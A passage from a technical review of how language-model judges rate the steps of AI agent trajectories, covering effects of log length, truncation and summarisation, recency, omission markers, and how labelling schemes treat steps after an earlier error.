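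The procedures also become less accurate on longer logs, even if each individual judgment is as reliable as in a short one. Suppose the step-by-step judge wrongly flags 5% of good steps, however long the history is. Because a false alarm ends the search, the judge has a 63% chance of reaching an error at step 10 but only an 8% chance of reaching one at step 50. Binary search needs about three correct decisions in a row for 8 steps and seven for 128. If each decision is right 80% of the time, its accuracy falls from 51% for 8 steps to 21% for 128.

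The results for naming the responsible agent are more informative, because Magentic-One has the same five agents however long the run is. Accuracy at naming the agent also declined with length, although less than accuracy at naming the step, and a larger number of candidates can't explain that decline. Either the tasks behind the longer logs were harder or the evidence was harder to find. The comparison can't separate these explanations because each length level contains different tasks. The labels may also be less reliable on long logs. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first annotations, and Zhang and colleagues left out most of the Magentic-One runs from one benchmark because the logs were so complex to annotate.

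Zhang and colleagues attribute the all-at-once procedure's poor step accuracy to the difficulty of retrieving a detail from a long context. The distances between the predicted and true steps partly support this. On the Magentic-One logs, the team counted a prediction as correct if it fell within a given distance of the true step.

| Allowed distance | All-at-once | Step-by-step | Binary search |
|---|---|---|---|
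| 0 | 4.4% | 7.9% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 12.1% | 14.7% | 13.8% |
| 3 | 30.2% | 18.1% | 22.4% |
| 5 | 43.1% | 33.6% | 36.2% |

The judge named a step within five of the error more often when it read the whole log (43.1% of the time) than under the other procedures. But that range covers 11 positions, so the average is 3.9% per position, close to the 4.4% for the exact step. Within the range, the judge was about as likely to name any other step as the right one. The result is less impressive for short logs, where 11 positions may cover most of the run.

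Step accuracy rose from 7.9% to 12.3% when the all-at-once judge first named an agent and the step-by-step judge then checked only that agent's actions, even though the first judge named the wrong agent in 43% of cases. The second judge also had fewer steps to check, and so fewer chances to raise a false alarm.

### Later results on the same data

Newer models do much better on the short logs. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, gave 126 of them to judges that could open and read the files. On the benchmark's attribution task, GPT-5.5 scored 0.516 in a single pass and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.373. A typical log here has only 2,400 tokens, so many of the judges' errors can't be explained by a long history.

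Progress has been slower on the Magentic-One logs. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, put the best published step accuracy at 28%. They also found that always naming the last step, without reading the log, is right 12% of the time. None of the three original procedures reached 12% on these logs, and the combined procedure only just did. The original scores are therefore a poor guide to how length affects a competent judge, because GPT-4o's accuracy on long logs was too low to fall much further.

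### Adding screenshots around the decisive one

Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SeekJudge*, came much closer to a clean test. They took 123 runs of computer-using agents in which one screenshot was enough to tell whether the agent had completed its task. The judge, a Qwen3-VL-8B model that read all its images at once, always received that screenshot. They added either other screenshots from the same run or noise images that took up the same number of tokens.

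Wan and colleagues scored the judge's verdicts on whole runs by F1, which combines precision (the share of accepted runs that had really succeeded) with recall (the share of successful runs that the judge accepted). F1 fell from 68 to 61 as the number of real screenshots grew. With noise images, it stayed level up to eight images and then rose. For this judge, the drop came from competing content rather than length.

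The decisive screenshot was always there, so a careful reader's verdict should have stayed the same. In the terms used for step ratings, almost all of the change was bias towards accepting runs. Recall rose slightly, while precision fell from 56% to 45%. For every 100 successful runs that the judge accepted, it also accepted about 79 failed ones at first and about 122 at the end. Sun and colleagues' judges on OSReward also tended to accept incomplete tasks as finished. Screenshots of an agent making progress may make completion look more plausible, even when the decisive screenshot shows that the task was not completed.

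This is the best evidence in this area that surrounding history can make a judge miss evidence it was given, but it is narrow. The test covers one fairly small model, and another model, GPT-5.5, selected the runs in which one screenshot was decisive. If GPT-5.5 was wrong about some of them, the added screenshots in those runs did carry relevant evidence. The test also varied the number of other images the judge received but not the position of the decisive one.

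### Searching before judging

Wan and colleagues designed their own judge, SeekJudge, to avoid putting many images into one prompt. It divides the work among four roles, all of which the same model can fill:

- Condense compares the screenshots before and after each action and writes a few lines about what changed.
- Ground identifies what the agent clicked on, since a raw action may record only coordinates.
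- Seek reads the resulting text timeline. If it needs more evidence, it picks a screenshot and asks a question about it, for up to eight rounds.
- Analyze answers the question from that one screenshot.

Seek then scores the whole run and classifies each step. Since it works from a timeline of the complete run, it rates each step in hindsight. Wan and colleagues tested versions without some of these parts on 278 runs in which human annotators had marked every step as correct or erroneous. Two stronger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, filled the roles.

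| Version | F1 for the whole run | F1 for erroneous steps |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 74.9 | 45.7 |
| Without the Seek–Analyze loop | 72.6 | 38.7 |
| Without the loop or Ground | 72.3 | 40.1 |
| Without the loop or Condense | 67.1 | 34.3 |

The loop improved the step ratings by 7.0 points and the verdicts on whole runs by only 2.3. This makes sense, because a verdict on a run often depends on a few screens, while an error can occur at any step. However, the test changed both how much evidence the judge had and how easy it was to find. Seek can't view any screenshots without the loop, and it loses the description of what each action changed without Condense. Either loss would make a judge worse even if it had no trouble with long records.

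A comparison on the same model avoids part of this problem. With Qwen3-VL-8B, SeekJudge reached an F1 of 27.3 on erroneous steps, against 21.2 for CUAJudge, which reads its screenshots together. SeekJudge caught 20.4% of the errors and CUAJudge caught 12.6%. But SeekJudge also flagged far more steps, and 41.4% of its flags were correct, compared with 66.7% of CUAJudge's. By these figures, only about a quarter of SeekJudge's extra flags were correct. That is better than flagging steps at random, since about 9% of all steps were erroneous, but a developer who wants few false alarms might prefer CUAJudge.

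Text logs can become too long for a judge to read in full, so Raj and colleagues treat finding the cause of a failure as a search problem. Their judges use tools to open parts of the record, and may settle on a plausible cause before they have looked far enough. In a method called Continual Search, the judge gives a first answer and is then told, in three further turns, to challenge that answer and look for evidence it has not yet examined. In the control condition, Passive Continuation, the judge also gets three further turns but only has to reconsider its answer. The table shows the scores after the first and fourth turns under each condition, on each benchmark's own measure.

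| Benchmark (median log length) | Judge | First answer | Passive Continuation | Continual Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MegaRCA-Mix (286,000 tokens) | Opus 4.8 | 0.471 | 0.479 | 0.608 |
| MegaRCA-Mix | GPT-5.5 | 0.356 | 0.569 | 0.569 |
| TRAIL (100,000 tokens) | Opus 4.8 | 0.482 | 0.488 | 0.543 |
| TRAIL | GPT-5.5 | 0.429 | 0.459 | 0.494 |
| Who&When, short logs (2,400 tokens) | Opus 4.8 | 0.373 | 0.349 | 0.349 |
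| Who&When, short logs | GPT-5.5 | 0.516 | 0.492 | 0.437 |

Continual Search helped on the long TRAIL logs but hurt on the short Who&When logs. On TRAIL, the gain came with more reading. Over four turns, the evidence Opus 4.8 had read grew from 20,000 to 24,000 tokens under Continual Search, but only to 21,000 under Passive Continuation. Extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain, because a majority vote over four independent Opus 4.8 answers cost almost twice as much and lowered the score to 0.430. On Who&When, the judge had usually read everything by its first answer, and Raj and colleagues suggest that the later turns then only pressured it to change that answer. GPT-5.5 fell from 65 correct answers out of 126 to 55.

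Some of the results fit the search account less well. GPT-5.5 gained as much on MegaRCA-Mix from simply reconsidering as from searching further. Raj and colleagues also divided each benchmark into thirds by log size, and Continual Search brought Opus 4.8 no improvement in the top third of MegaRCA-Mix or of TELBench, a benchmark of research agents. We would expect the largest gain there if unread evidence were the main obstacle. These groups contain only about 17 and 11 logs, so the absence of a gain is weak evidence too. Perhaps four turns weren't enough for the longest logs.

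A step judge has this problem only if it chooses what to read. A judge with the full prefix in its prompt has no unopened files. Its difficulty is closer to the one in Wan and colleagues' screenshot test, where the model received the evidence but used it poorly. Telling such a judge to keep looking may help no more than it did on the short Who&When logs.

### Do judges favour recent steps?

In a prefix view, the rated action comes last, and the steps just before it are often the most relevant. In the bug fix, the agent read the pricing rule at step 8 and applied it at step 9, so a judge is right to give step 8 more weight than step 1. A recency effect occurs when recent steps influence the rating more than their relevance warrants, so a study has to control for relevance before it can show one.

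The most cited evidence comes from generated text, not ratings. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) studied conversations in which a simulated user supplied new documents at each turn and the model wrote a summary with citations. In summaries written at the second turn, 48% of citations went to documents from the first turn and 49% to those from the second. By the eighth turn, documents from that turn received 20% of citations, while those from turns 2 and 3 received 8%. An even spread would give each turn 12.5%.

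The documents from the first turn also did better than those in the middle, which is why Laban and Hayashi call the pattern "loss-in-middle-turns". If only recency mattered, the first-turn documents would have done worst. The figures are averages over 15 models, and the effect was generally weaker in the more capable ones.

It is uncertain how far this applies to step judges. A citation shows that the model used a document but doesn't measure how much the document would have changed a rating. The model had also written a summary at every earlier turn, so by turn 8 it was revising its own text and had an obvious reason to add the new material. A step judge usually receives the whole history in one prompt and has written none of it.

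Song, Su and colleagues (2025) tested ratings of single steps in *PRMBENCH*, but the steps were mathematical reasoning rather than agent actions. They had GPT-4o rewrite correct solutions to contain errors, then asked models to judge each step. Solutions averaged 13.4 steps. The commercial general-purpose models were about equally accurate at every error position, and some specialised models, including Math-Shepherd-7B and ReasonEval-7B, improved at later positions. If a longer history hid evidence, later errors should have been harder to detect.

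That improvement may not mean better judgment. ReasonEval-7B was right about 95.5% of correct steps but only 21.2% of erroneous ones, because it approved nearly everything. If its scores drift downwards as a solution gets longer, it will catch more late errors but also reject more correct late steps. Accuracy on erroneous steps alone can't reveal this, just as recall alone couldn't show whether Mohammadi's judges told faulty runs from clean ones. Different kinds of error also occurred at different points, with the first circular argument at step 4.9 on average and the first overconfident false claim at step 11.4. The results do count against a large general penalty for later steps, at least in solutions of this length. They provide little evidence about recency, because Song and colleagues compared errors at different positions without moving the evidence against a given error.

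### Early answers and the labelling convention

A judge can also seem to favour early steps. Naagarajan and Streif studied failures of customer-service agents. In most of them, the agent took no harmful action but gave up on the task. To find the decisive step, they replayed each run and looked for the first action after which the goal was out of reach. In their largest set, only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had such a step. For the rest, they labelled the step where the agent gave up, normally at the end of the run.

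In the sets where agents mostly gave up, a rule that always named the last step was 88% accurate for an 8-billion-parameter Llama agent on airline tasks, 96% for the same agent on retail tasks, and 67% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama agent on airline tasks. GPT-4o did worse than this rule in all three sets because it tended to name an early root cause. At first sight, this looks like the opposite of a recency effect.

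The more likely explanation is that the judge's answers and the labels were based on different definitions of the decisive step. When Naagarajan and Streif told a second judge, Mistral-Small-24B, that the decisive step in such a failure is the point where the agent gives up, its accuracy on the same airline trajectories rose from 41% to 85% for the smaller agent and from 5% to 31% for the larger one. Only the definition in the prompt had changed. Most of what looked like a preference for early steps was therefore a reasonable reading of an unclear question. The judge was still less accurate than the last-step rule, narrowly for the smaller agent and by a wide margin for the larger one.

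This also matters for step ratings. If a judge marks down an early wrong turn more than the later step at which the agent stopped, it may be treating the wrong turn as the cause of the failure. To attribute this pattern to position, researchers have to tell the judge which of the two steps to penalise.

Among these studies, another experiment by Laban and Hayashi came closest to moving the same evidence. Their simulated users revealed a task's requirements one at a time over several turns. In one variant, a final message repeated all the requirements, and the model got another attempt. On four tasks, this raised GPT-4o's average score from 59.1 to 76.6 and GPT-4o-mini's from 50.4 to 66.5. Placing the requirements close to where the model used them may have helped, but they were also repeated and gathered in one place, and the model had an extra attempt. None of these experiments varied only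 the distance between a piece of evidence and a rated action, so a general recency effect on step ratings is unproven.

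## What changes when a trajectory is cut or summarised to fit?

Long trajectories often exceed what a judge can read or what a developer wants to pay for, so the developer shortens them. This can change a rating however well the judge reads what remains, because the missing text may contain evidence the judge needs.

A change in rating after a trajectory is shortened is often not bias in the sense defined earlier. If a cut removes the only proof that an action was wrong, even a perfectly careful judge would rate the action higher, because that is the best estimate from what remains. The rating is still wrong, and a better judge model can't correct it because the developer has removed the evidence it would need.

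### Five ways to shorten a 40-step trajectory

Suppose an agent has to move a company's invoices into a new accounting system. Step 1 contains the request, which ends with an instruction not to email any customers. At step 14 the agent imports the invoices in batches of 500, and the import fails because the server runs out of memory. At step 38 it retries the import one invoice at a time, but leaves on an option that emails every customer. The trajectory has 40 steps of 1,000 tokens each, and the judge has to rate step 38 from a prefix view of at most 10,000 tokens. The full prefix is 38,000 tokens, so it has to be shortened by about three-quarters.

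With the full prefix, a careful judge would rate the retry low because it breaks the user's instruction, but wouldn't object to the slow import, because the failure at step 14 explains it. The rating is therefore too high if step 1 is lost and too low if step 14 is lost. The table shows what each method keeps if the judge's prompt doesn't repeat the request separately.

| Method | What the judge receives | Instruction in step 1 | Failure in step 14 |
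|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the last steps | Steps 29–38 | Lost | Lost |
| Keep the beginning and end | Steps 1–5 and 34–38 | Kept | Lost |
| Cap each step | The first 243 tokens of steps 1–37, and all of step 38 | Lost if it comes late in the step | Command kept, error probably lost |
| Summarise old steps | A 5,000-token summary of steps 1–33, and all of steps 34–38 | Depends on the summary | Probably kept, but perhaps without the cause |
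| Select by relevance | Step 38 and the nine steps most similar to it | May be lost | Probably kept |

Keeping only the last steps removes whatever the agent learned or agreed to early on. The failure-localization method does this when a trajectory exceeds 8,192 tokens, dropping the oldest steps first. In the example, this cuts both the ban on emails and the memory failure, so the judge may approve the emails and object to the slow import. These errors push the rating in opposite directions, so it may look reasonable even though both reasons behind it are wrong.

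Keeping only the beginning and end of a trajectory preserves the request but removes the middle, where agents often try things, fail and recover. The judge would catch the forbidden emails, but it might also mark the agent down for importing invoices one at a time. In other trajectories, it could mistake a repeated attempt for a first one or miss a condition that the agent had met halfway through.

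A cap on the length of each step keeps the whole sequence of actions, which makes the missing text harder to notice. Step 1 may lose the instruction at its end. At step 14, the judge sees the import command but not the error at the end of the log, so it may infer that the import worked and that step 38 is a needless duplicate. In this case, cutting step 14 short could mislead the judge more than leaving it out.

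The summary has about 150 tokens for each old step. It will probably mention that an import failed, but it may leave out the memory error or reduce the ban on emails to "the user had some preferences about notifications". Exact values and wording are lost first, and the summary may also contain mistakes that the judge can't check. SeekJudge's condensed timeline is less risky because its judge can go back to the original screenshots.

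Selecting steps by relevance would probably keep step 14, which ran almost the same command. It would keep step 1 only if the selection method connected "do not email any customers" with an option in an import command. Selection also makes it harder to establish that something never happened. If the judge sees ten of the 38 steps and none of them makes a backup, those steps don't show whether the agent skipped the backup or the selection left it out, so the judge may wrongly penalise the agent for a missing prerequisite.

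Steps 1, 14 and 31–38 come to exactly 10,000 tokens, so the budget has room for both crucial steps. A developer can easily decide in advance to keep the request, but predicting that step 14 will matter at step 38 is much harder.

### Rejudging episodes without the cuts

Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, measured how moderate truncation affected a judge on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle requests from airline and retail customers. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, graded each whole episode pass or fail. It received at most the first 600 characters of each tool result. If a transcript exceeded 12,000 characters, the judge received only the beginning and end, with a marker where the middle had been.

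Im then had the judge reread 120 episodes in full. Eight verdicts (6.7%) changed, five from fail to pass and three from pass to fail. When the judge also had the company's policy document, five verdicts (4.2%) changed, four to pass and one to fail. Across the whole study, two calls to the judge on the same input disagreed 1.8% of the time, which would be about two episodes in 120, so noise may account for some of the changes.

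The complete text didn't make the judges noticeably more accurate either. Im weighted the 120 episodes to represent all 2,160 in the study and compared the verdicts with human labels of whether the agent had handled the task correctly. With the complete text, agreement went from 58.4% to 60.4% for the judge without the policy and from 62.2% to 61.5% for the judge with it. The confidence intervals for both changes included zero.

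This does not show that truncation is harmless. The cuts were mild. Only 57 of the 120 transcripts exceeded the 12,000-character limit, and the judge could read up to 46% of the longest, which had 26,195 characters. By comparison, only 26% of the prefix fits in the invoice example. The judge also gave verdicts on whole episodes, and such verdicts may depend less on the middle of the record than ratings of single steps do.

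The judge was also already poor at detecting failures, so shortening the text could not make it much worse. It passed 92.3% of the episodes that failed the benchmark's own check of the final database. In 11 episodes, human annotators had confirmed that the agent changed the database when it should not have. The judge passed all 11 with the shortened text and 10 with the complete text. GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, passed only six of the 11, but Im ran it only on complete transcripts, so the effect of truncation on a more discriminating judge is unknown.

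### When a cut makes a good action look wrong

Im's study also used GPT-4.1-mini to judge single actions in some runs. The model approved or rejected each change to the database before the agent made it. It received at most 800 characters of each of the latest 20 messages. If these came to more than 6,000 characters, it received only the latest eight messages.

In one retail episode, the agent tried to modify an order, which was allowed because the order was still pending. The gate rejected the change five times, and the last four rejections said that the conversation did not confirm the pending status. The status appeared at character 950 of a 1,304-character tool result, so the 800-character cap had removed it. In another episode, the gate rejected a legitimate cancellation and return for lack of proof of the customer's identity. The agent had authenticated the customer early in the conversation,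 but five long tool results had pushed the view over its limit, and the shortened window no longer included the authentication.

Both objections were reasonable given the text the gate received, but wrong given the full record. Im traced these two episodes but did not repair the gate and rerun the experiment, so it is unclear how often this happened. It could have happened often, since 59.4% of retail tool results exceeded 800 characters.

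The judge is likely to rate an action too low if a cut removes proof that the agent met a condition, as in these episodes, and too high if it removes the condition itself, such as the ban on emails. Because the error can go either way, a developer can't correct for truncation by adding a fixed amount to every rating.

### How published systems shorten the record

Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*, describe LiteTrajEval, a system that fits each trajectory into 50,000 characters by fixed rules. The same trajectory always produces the same text, so a change in the rating can't come from a differently worded summary. The system works in four stages:

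- It rewrites tool results in more compact formats.
- It replaces text that repeats an earlier output with a short reference to it.
- It classifies each step as normal, a warning or an error, and sets a minimum length for each class, with the highest minimum for errors.
- It shortens the longest outputs of normal steps first, then those of warnings, and those of errors last.

Within a step, LiteTrajEval selects pieces of text one at a time. The next piece $u^*$ is the one that maximises

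$$\lambda\,\mathrm{sim}(u,a)-(1-\lambda)\max_{v\in S}\mathrm{sim}(u,v).$$

Here $a$ is the task together with the step's input, $S$ is the set of pieces already selected, and $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how similar two texts are. The first term favours relevant text, the second penalises repetition, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

LiteTrajEval would do well on the invoice example. It reserves space for the task, so the ban on emails would be kept, and it would classify step 14 as an error. If steps 1, 14 and 38 keep all their text, 7,000 tokens remain for the other 35 steps, or 200 each.

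Shortening a trajectory by protecting the steps that rules flag would work less well if the important step looked normal. Phan and colleagues tested whether their rules could detect failures without a language model. The rules flagged at least one step in 25 of 44 failed runs from Magentic-One and in 9 of 29 failed retail runs. In the other runs, they classified every step as normal, so the decisive mistake had no extra protection. One retail agent, for example, cancelled a customer's entire order when the customer wanted to cancel only a garden hose, and no error message exposed the mistake.

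LiteTrajEval located failures better than AgentRx, an earlier system that makes several calls to a model. With GPT-5-mini in both systems, LiteTrajEval came within three steps of 83% of the failures that humans had marked in the Magentic-One runs, compared with 45% for AgentRx. On the retail runs, the figures were 82% and 59%. These percentages exclude runs in which the system reported no failure. But the systems also differ in their prompts and procedures, and Phan and colleagues did not run their judge on complete transcripts, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of shortening the text. The average retail transcript, at 35,870 characters, was already below the limit.

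*StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model to watch a coding agent and stop runs that are likely to fail. The model's input is much narrower, containing the number of steps so far and the last three actions with their observations, but not the task description. The system cuts each action to at most 700 characters and each observation to at most 900. If the input still exceeds 1,600 tokens, the system removes text from the middle of the window and marks the gap. It rejects any input that is still too long rather than silently cutting it again.

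In the invoice example, StopLoss would receive only steps 36–38, which contain neither crucial fact. That may matter less here because StopLoss estimates whether the whole run will fail, which is a value question. Liang and colleagues also gave the same windows to six general-purpose models. They compared windows at similar levels of spending and measured how often each model assigned a higher risk of failure to a window from a failing run than to one from a successful run. The models scored between 0.60 and 0.75 across four settings, where chance is 0.5. A recent window therefore carries some information about the outcome, but Liang and colleagues did not test longer windows, so the effect of leaving out the earlier steps is unknown.

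Two of Liang and colleagues' cases show how a narrow window could mislead. In one run, the agent had repeatedly tried to recover a stuck terminal in its most recent steps. StopLoss gave the run a failure score of 0.955, but it later succeeded. In another, the agent reported that local tests had passed and that it was ready to finish. The failure score never rose above 0.550, but the run failed. A longer history might have helped in either case, though they did not check.

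In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a judge ranks three possible next actions before a computer-using agent carries one out. The judge receives a list of all earlier actions, the agent's reasoning from the last five steps, and up to five recent screenshots. When the text grows too long, a one-line note of the omission replaces the oldest steps.

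Until then, this view would show that the agent had tried an import at step 14 but would no longer include the screenshot with the error. The judge's instructions against repeating failed actions wouldn't help, because they cover only the last three steps. The system also removes old screenshots four at a time to reuse more of the previous prompt, so the number of screenshots varies between neighbouring steps for a reason unrelated to the task. Nguyen and colleagues did not test whether this variation, or the line about omitted steps, affects the ranking.

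### Cuts that nobody reports

Length limits and logging code can cut text before anyone assembles the judge's prompt. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, used both string matching and a judge model to score twelve models' answers to questions about Indian financial regulation. Eleven of the models had answer limits ranging from 200 to 2,048 tokens, and the twelfth had no explicit limit. The logging code also cut some of the stored answers. A judge that reads a shortened answer from a log can't tell whether the model stopped there or the logging code cut the rest.

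Pall disclosed these limits and reran eleven of the models with a common limit of 512 tokens. Accuracy under string matching changed by at most 4.2 percentage points for ten of them, but rose by 10.6 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B. The rerun also used a different service for five models, so the changes can't be attributed to the limit alone. The results concern single answers scored by fixed rules, not a judge's ratings of agent steps. Still, they show that a score can change substantially when pipeline details that readers rarely see also change.

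The same problem can affect agent trajectories. If a logging tool keeps only the first 800 characters of each observation, no later judge can see the rest, even when given the "full" log. Comparing that log with a shorter version would then understate the effect of truncation. Im could rejudge the episodes properly because the complete transcripts still existed. The material for the human annotators had a similar cut, but Im discovered and fixed it before they started labelling.

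Undisclosed cuts also make a judge's errors hard to interpret. A reader who didn't know the limit would probably have blamed the retail gate's model for overlooking the order status.

### Does marking an omission change the rating?

Sometimes it should. Suppose that 90% of customer-service agents authenticate the customer, that they are equally likely to do so in any of the 20 messages so far, and that the judge sees only the last eight, none of which contains an authentication. If the judge believes that these eight messages are the whole conversation, it will conclude that the agent never authenticated the customer. If a marker states that 12 earlier messages are missing, the probability that the agent did so is

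$$\frac{0.9\times\frac{12}{20}}{0.9\times\frac{12}{20}+0.1}\approx 0.84.$$

The same eight messages therefore support opposite conclusions depending on whether the judge knows about the gap. Marking the gap gives the judge new information, so part of any resulting change in the rating is justified.

Direct evidence that judges use markers this way is hard to find. None of the systems above was tested on the same cut with and without a marker. In Im's experiment, the prompt described the transcript as complete even when a marker showed that the middle was missing, and restoring the text removed both the gap and the marker. *StopLoss* told its general-purpose judges that they were seeing only recent steps, but had no comparison group that wasn't told. *ArcANE* (2026), which evaluates whether role-playing models stay in character, marks gaps by keeping the original numbering when a response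 is missing. This simple method would also work for agent steps, since a jump from step 5 to step 34 is easy to see.

Mohammadi comes closest to testing such a notice. The judge that saw only the customer's request and the agent's reply was told that the steps were unavailable and that their absence was not evidence of a failure. It still had a false-alarm rate of 33%. Because no version left the notice out, we can't tell whether it reduced false alarms.

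A direct test would show a judge the same action with the complete prefix, with a cut prefix and no marker, and with the same cut prefix and a marker. It would need both good actions that the missing text justifies and bad actions that it exposes, to distinguish better judgment from mere caution.

Even a judge that used markers perfectly would gain less from them when the rule it needed was among the missing messages. The retail gate had the rule requiring proof of the customer's identity, so a marker could have indicated that the proof might be in the missing messages. In the invoice example, the missing messages included the user's instruction not to send emails. A note that steps 1–28 were omitted might make the judge less confident, but the judge still wouldn't know about that instruction.

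## Should an earlier error or success change the rating of a later step?

A mistake the agent made ten steps earlier, or an early success, could affect how a judge with the complete history rates the next action. Whether it should affect the rating depends on what the rating measures.

### Three targets for a rating

Let $V$ be the probability that the agent will complete the task from a given point. A developer might want a step rating to measure any of these:

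- Local correctness: whether the action was sound, given what the agent had to work with at the time.
- Success probability after the step: V(after).
- Improvement: V(after) − V(before), the amount by which the step changed the agent's prospects.

The value question asks for V(after), while the progress question is closer to improvement.

In a constructed example, an agent has to calculate a company's March sales from a table and email the total to a manager. It starts with a 0.7 chance of success. It then filters its copy of the table by delivery date instead of sale date, which removes rows it needs. Next it adds up the remaining rows correctly. Finally it notices the mistake, reloads the table and filters it properly. Its chance of success doesn't fully recover, because the detour used up some of its allowed steps.

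| Step | Locally correct? | V(before) | V(after) | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters by the wrong date | No | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| Adds up the remaining rows | Yes, given that table | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Reloads the table and filters it properly | Yes | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.3 |

The repair is locally correct, but it leaves the agent with a lower chance of success than it had before the error. The repair raises that chance a lot only because the error had lowered it. A judge is therefore right to take the earlier error into account when it rates V(after) at 0.6. If it also lowers its rating of the repair's local correctness because of that error, it is biased.

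Improvements also add up over a trajectory of $T$ steps:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(V_t-V_{t-1}) = V_T-V_0,$$

where $V_t$ is the success probability after step $t$. The three steps above sum to −0.1, so the credit for the repair doesn't cancel the cost of the error.

Early success creates the opposite problem. Suppose in another run the agent finds a finished March report, which raises its chance of success from 0.70 to 0.95. It then copies the total without noticing that the report gives figures in thousands. Its chance falls only to 0.80 because it may still catch the mistake when it writes the email. This careless step is locally wrong and its improvement is −0.15, but its V(after) is higher than the repair's (0.80 against 0.60). A judge should therefore rate it above the repair if the target is V(after), and below the repair if the target is local correctness or improvement.

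Local correctness also poses a difficulty, as the second step in the table shows. The agent correctly added the numbers it had, but they came from a table it had produced itself and could have checked. Labelling schemes differ on how to treat such steps.

### How labelling schemes treat steps after an error

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) penalises later steps for an earlier error. The benchmark contains 1,000 trajectories, in which five models used tools to answer research questions, call functions and serve customers. Human annotators labelled each of the 8,509 steps +1 (correct and effective), 0 (neutral or exploratory) or −1 (incorrect or harmful). Once an agent makes an error, every later step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent explicitly corrects the error or starts a subtask that doesn't depend on it. A step that corrects an earlier error gets +1.

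The rule prevents an agent from getting credit for competent work based on a false premise, and it spares annotators from deciding how good such work is. But it also makes a rating of −1 ambiguous, because the agent may have made a new mistake or taken a sensible step after an earlier one.

*AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound recordings, has a similar rule but defines dependence more precisely. A later step inherits the error if it uses the false claim as a premise it needs. If the step drops or contradicts the claim and contains no mistake of its own, it counts as correct.

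Many schemes for mathematical reasoning stop at the first error. Researchers use them to train process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, label steps only up to the first wrong one because the correctness of anything after it is hard to define. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, give the same reason. In their formulation, the log-probability that the first error is at step $j$ is

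$$\log p(j)=\log r(\text{wrong}\mid s_{1:j})+\sum_{t<j}\log r(\text{correct}\mid s_{1:t}),$$

where $s_{1:t}$ is the solution up to step $t$ and $r$ is the model's probability for a label. Nothing after step $j$ appears in the formula. A model trained this way can still produce a score for a repair, but its training contained no labels for steps that follow an error. *Cliff* (2026), a recent method, also builds its rewards on the first mistake.

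A third family estimates the chance of success. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines the reward for a step as the probability that the final answer will be correct, given the problem and all the steps so far. This is V(after), so an unrepaired error lowers the score of every later step, even the sound ones.

The three actions from the sales example get quite different labels under these schemes.

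| Scheme | Wrong filter | Adding up the rows | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the error forward | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Stop at the first error | Wrong | No label | No label |
| Estimate success | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A judge can therefore match one set of labels poorly because it applied the convention used to create another. Similarly, changing the definition of the decisive step changed the accuracy of Naagarajan and Streif's judge.

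None of these schemes labels improvement directly. A developer could subtract one estimate of success from the next, but the result would be noisy. Li and colleagues use training data in which a model continued each partial solution 16 times and the share of correct answers served as the estimate. If the true probabilities before and after the repair are 0.3 and 0.6, the two estimates have standard errors of about 0.11 and 0.12, and their difference has a standard error of

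$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3\times0.7}{16}+\frac{0.6\times0.4}{16}}\approx0.17.$$

Even an improvement of 0.3 is less than two standard errors from zero. Most steps change the prospects by much less, so measuring their improvement would take many more continuations. Li and colleagues train their model to predict both each estimate and its reliability.

A label can also depend explicitly on earlier success. *SCOPE-RL* (2026), a training method for mathematical reasoning, has a "reversion" label for steps in which a model needlessly abandons a correct line of reasoning. A step that begins "let me reconsider" may be a useful correction if the previous step was wrong, but a reversion if it was right. Here the history should change the rating even if the wording of the step is identical.

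### How well judges apply the rule

Two people independently labelled each trajectory in AgentProcessBench and agreed on 89.1% of steps. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.767. The annotators had seen suggested labels from three language models, which could have made their answers more alike. Fan and colleagues therefore had a separate group relabel 100 trajectories without the suggestions, and the new labels matched the originals on 84.1% of steps. The suggestions may have raised agreement a little, but they can't explain most of it.

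The error-propagation rule probably also raised agreement between annotators. If two annotators agree on where an unrepaired error occurred, the rule determines the labels of all the steps that depend on that error.

Fan and colleagues tested 20 models as judges. Each judge saw a complete trajectory and labelled all its steps in one answer. The prompt told the judge to use only what the agent could have known at each step, but the judge still had hindsight because it could see the later steps. The team measured the share of correct step labels and how often a judge found the first error. For the second measure, they also counted a judge as correct on a run if neither it nor the annotators found an error.

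| Judge | Step labels correct | First error correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, thinking | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.1% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.3% | 37.5% |

A judge that labelled every step +1 would be right about 63% of the time, by a rough calculation from the published label counts. Eight of the 20 models labelled steps less accurately than that.

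Fan and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for steps after an error, and that figure would be hard to interpret anyway. Suppose an agent makes an error at step 3 of a 10-step run and never repairs it, and every later step depends on it. A judge that finds the error and rates every step from there on −1 gets all ten labels right. A judge that misses the error and approves everything gets two right. In both cases, the score on steps 4 to 10 reflects a single decision about step 3. Repairs and independent subtasks are the informative cases, because the judge has to recognise that the penalty should stop.

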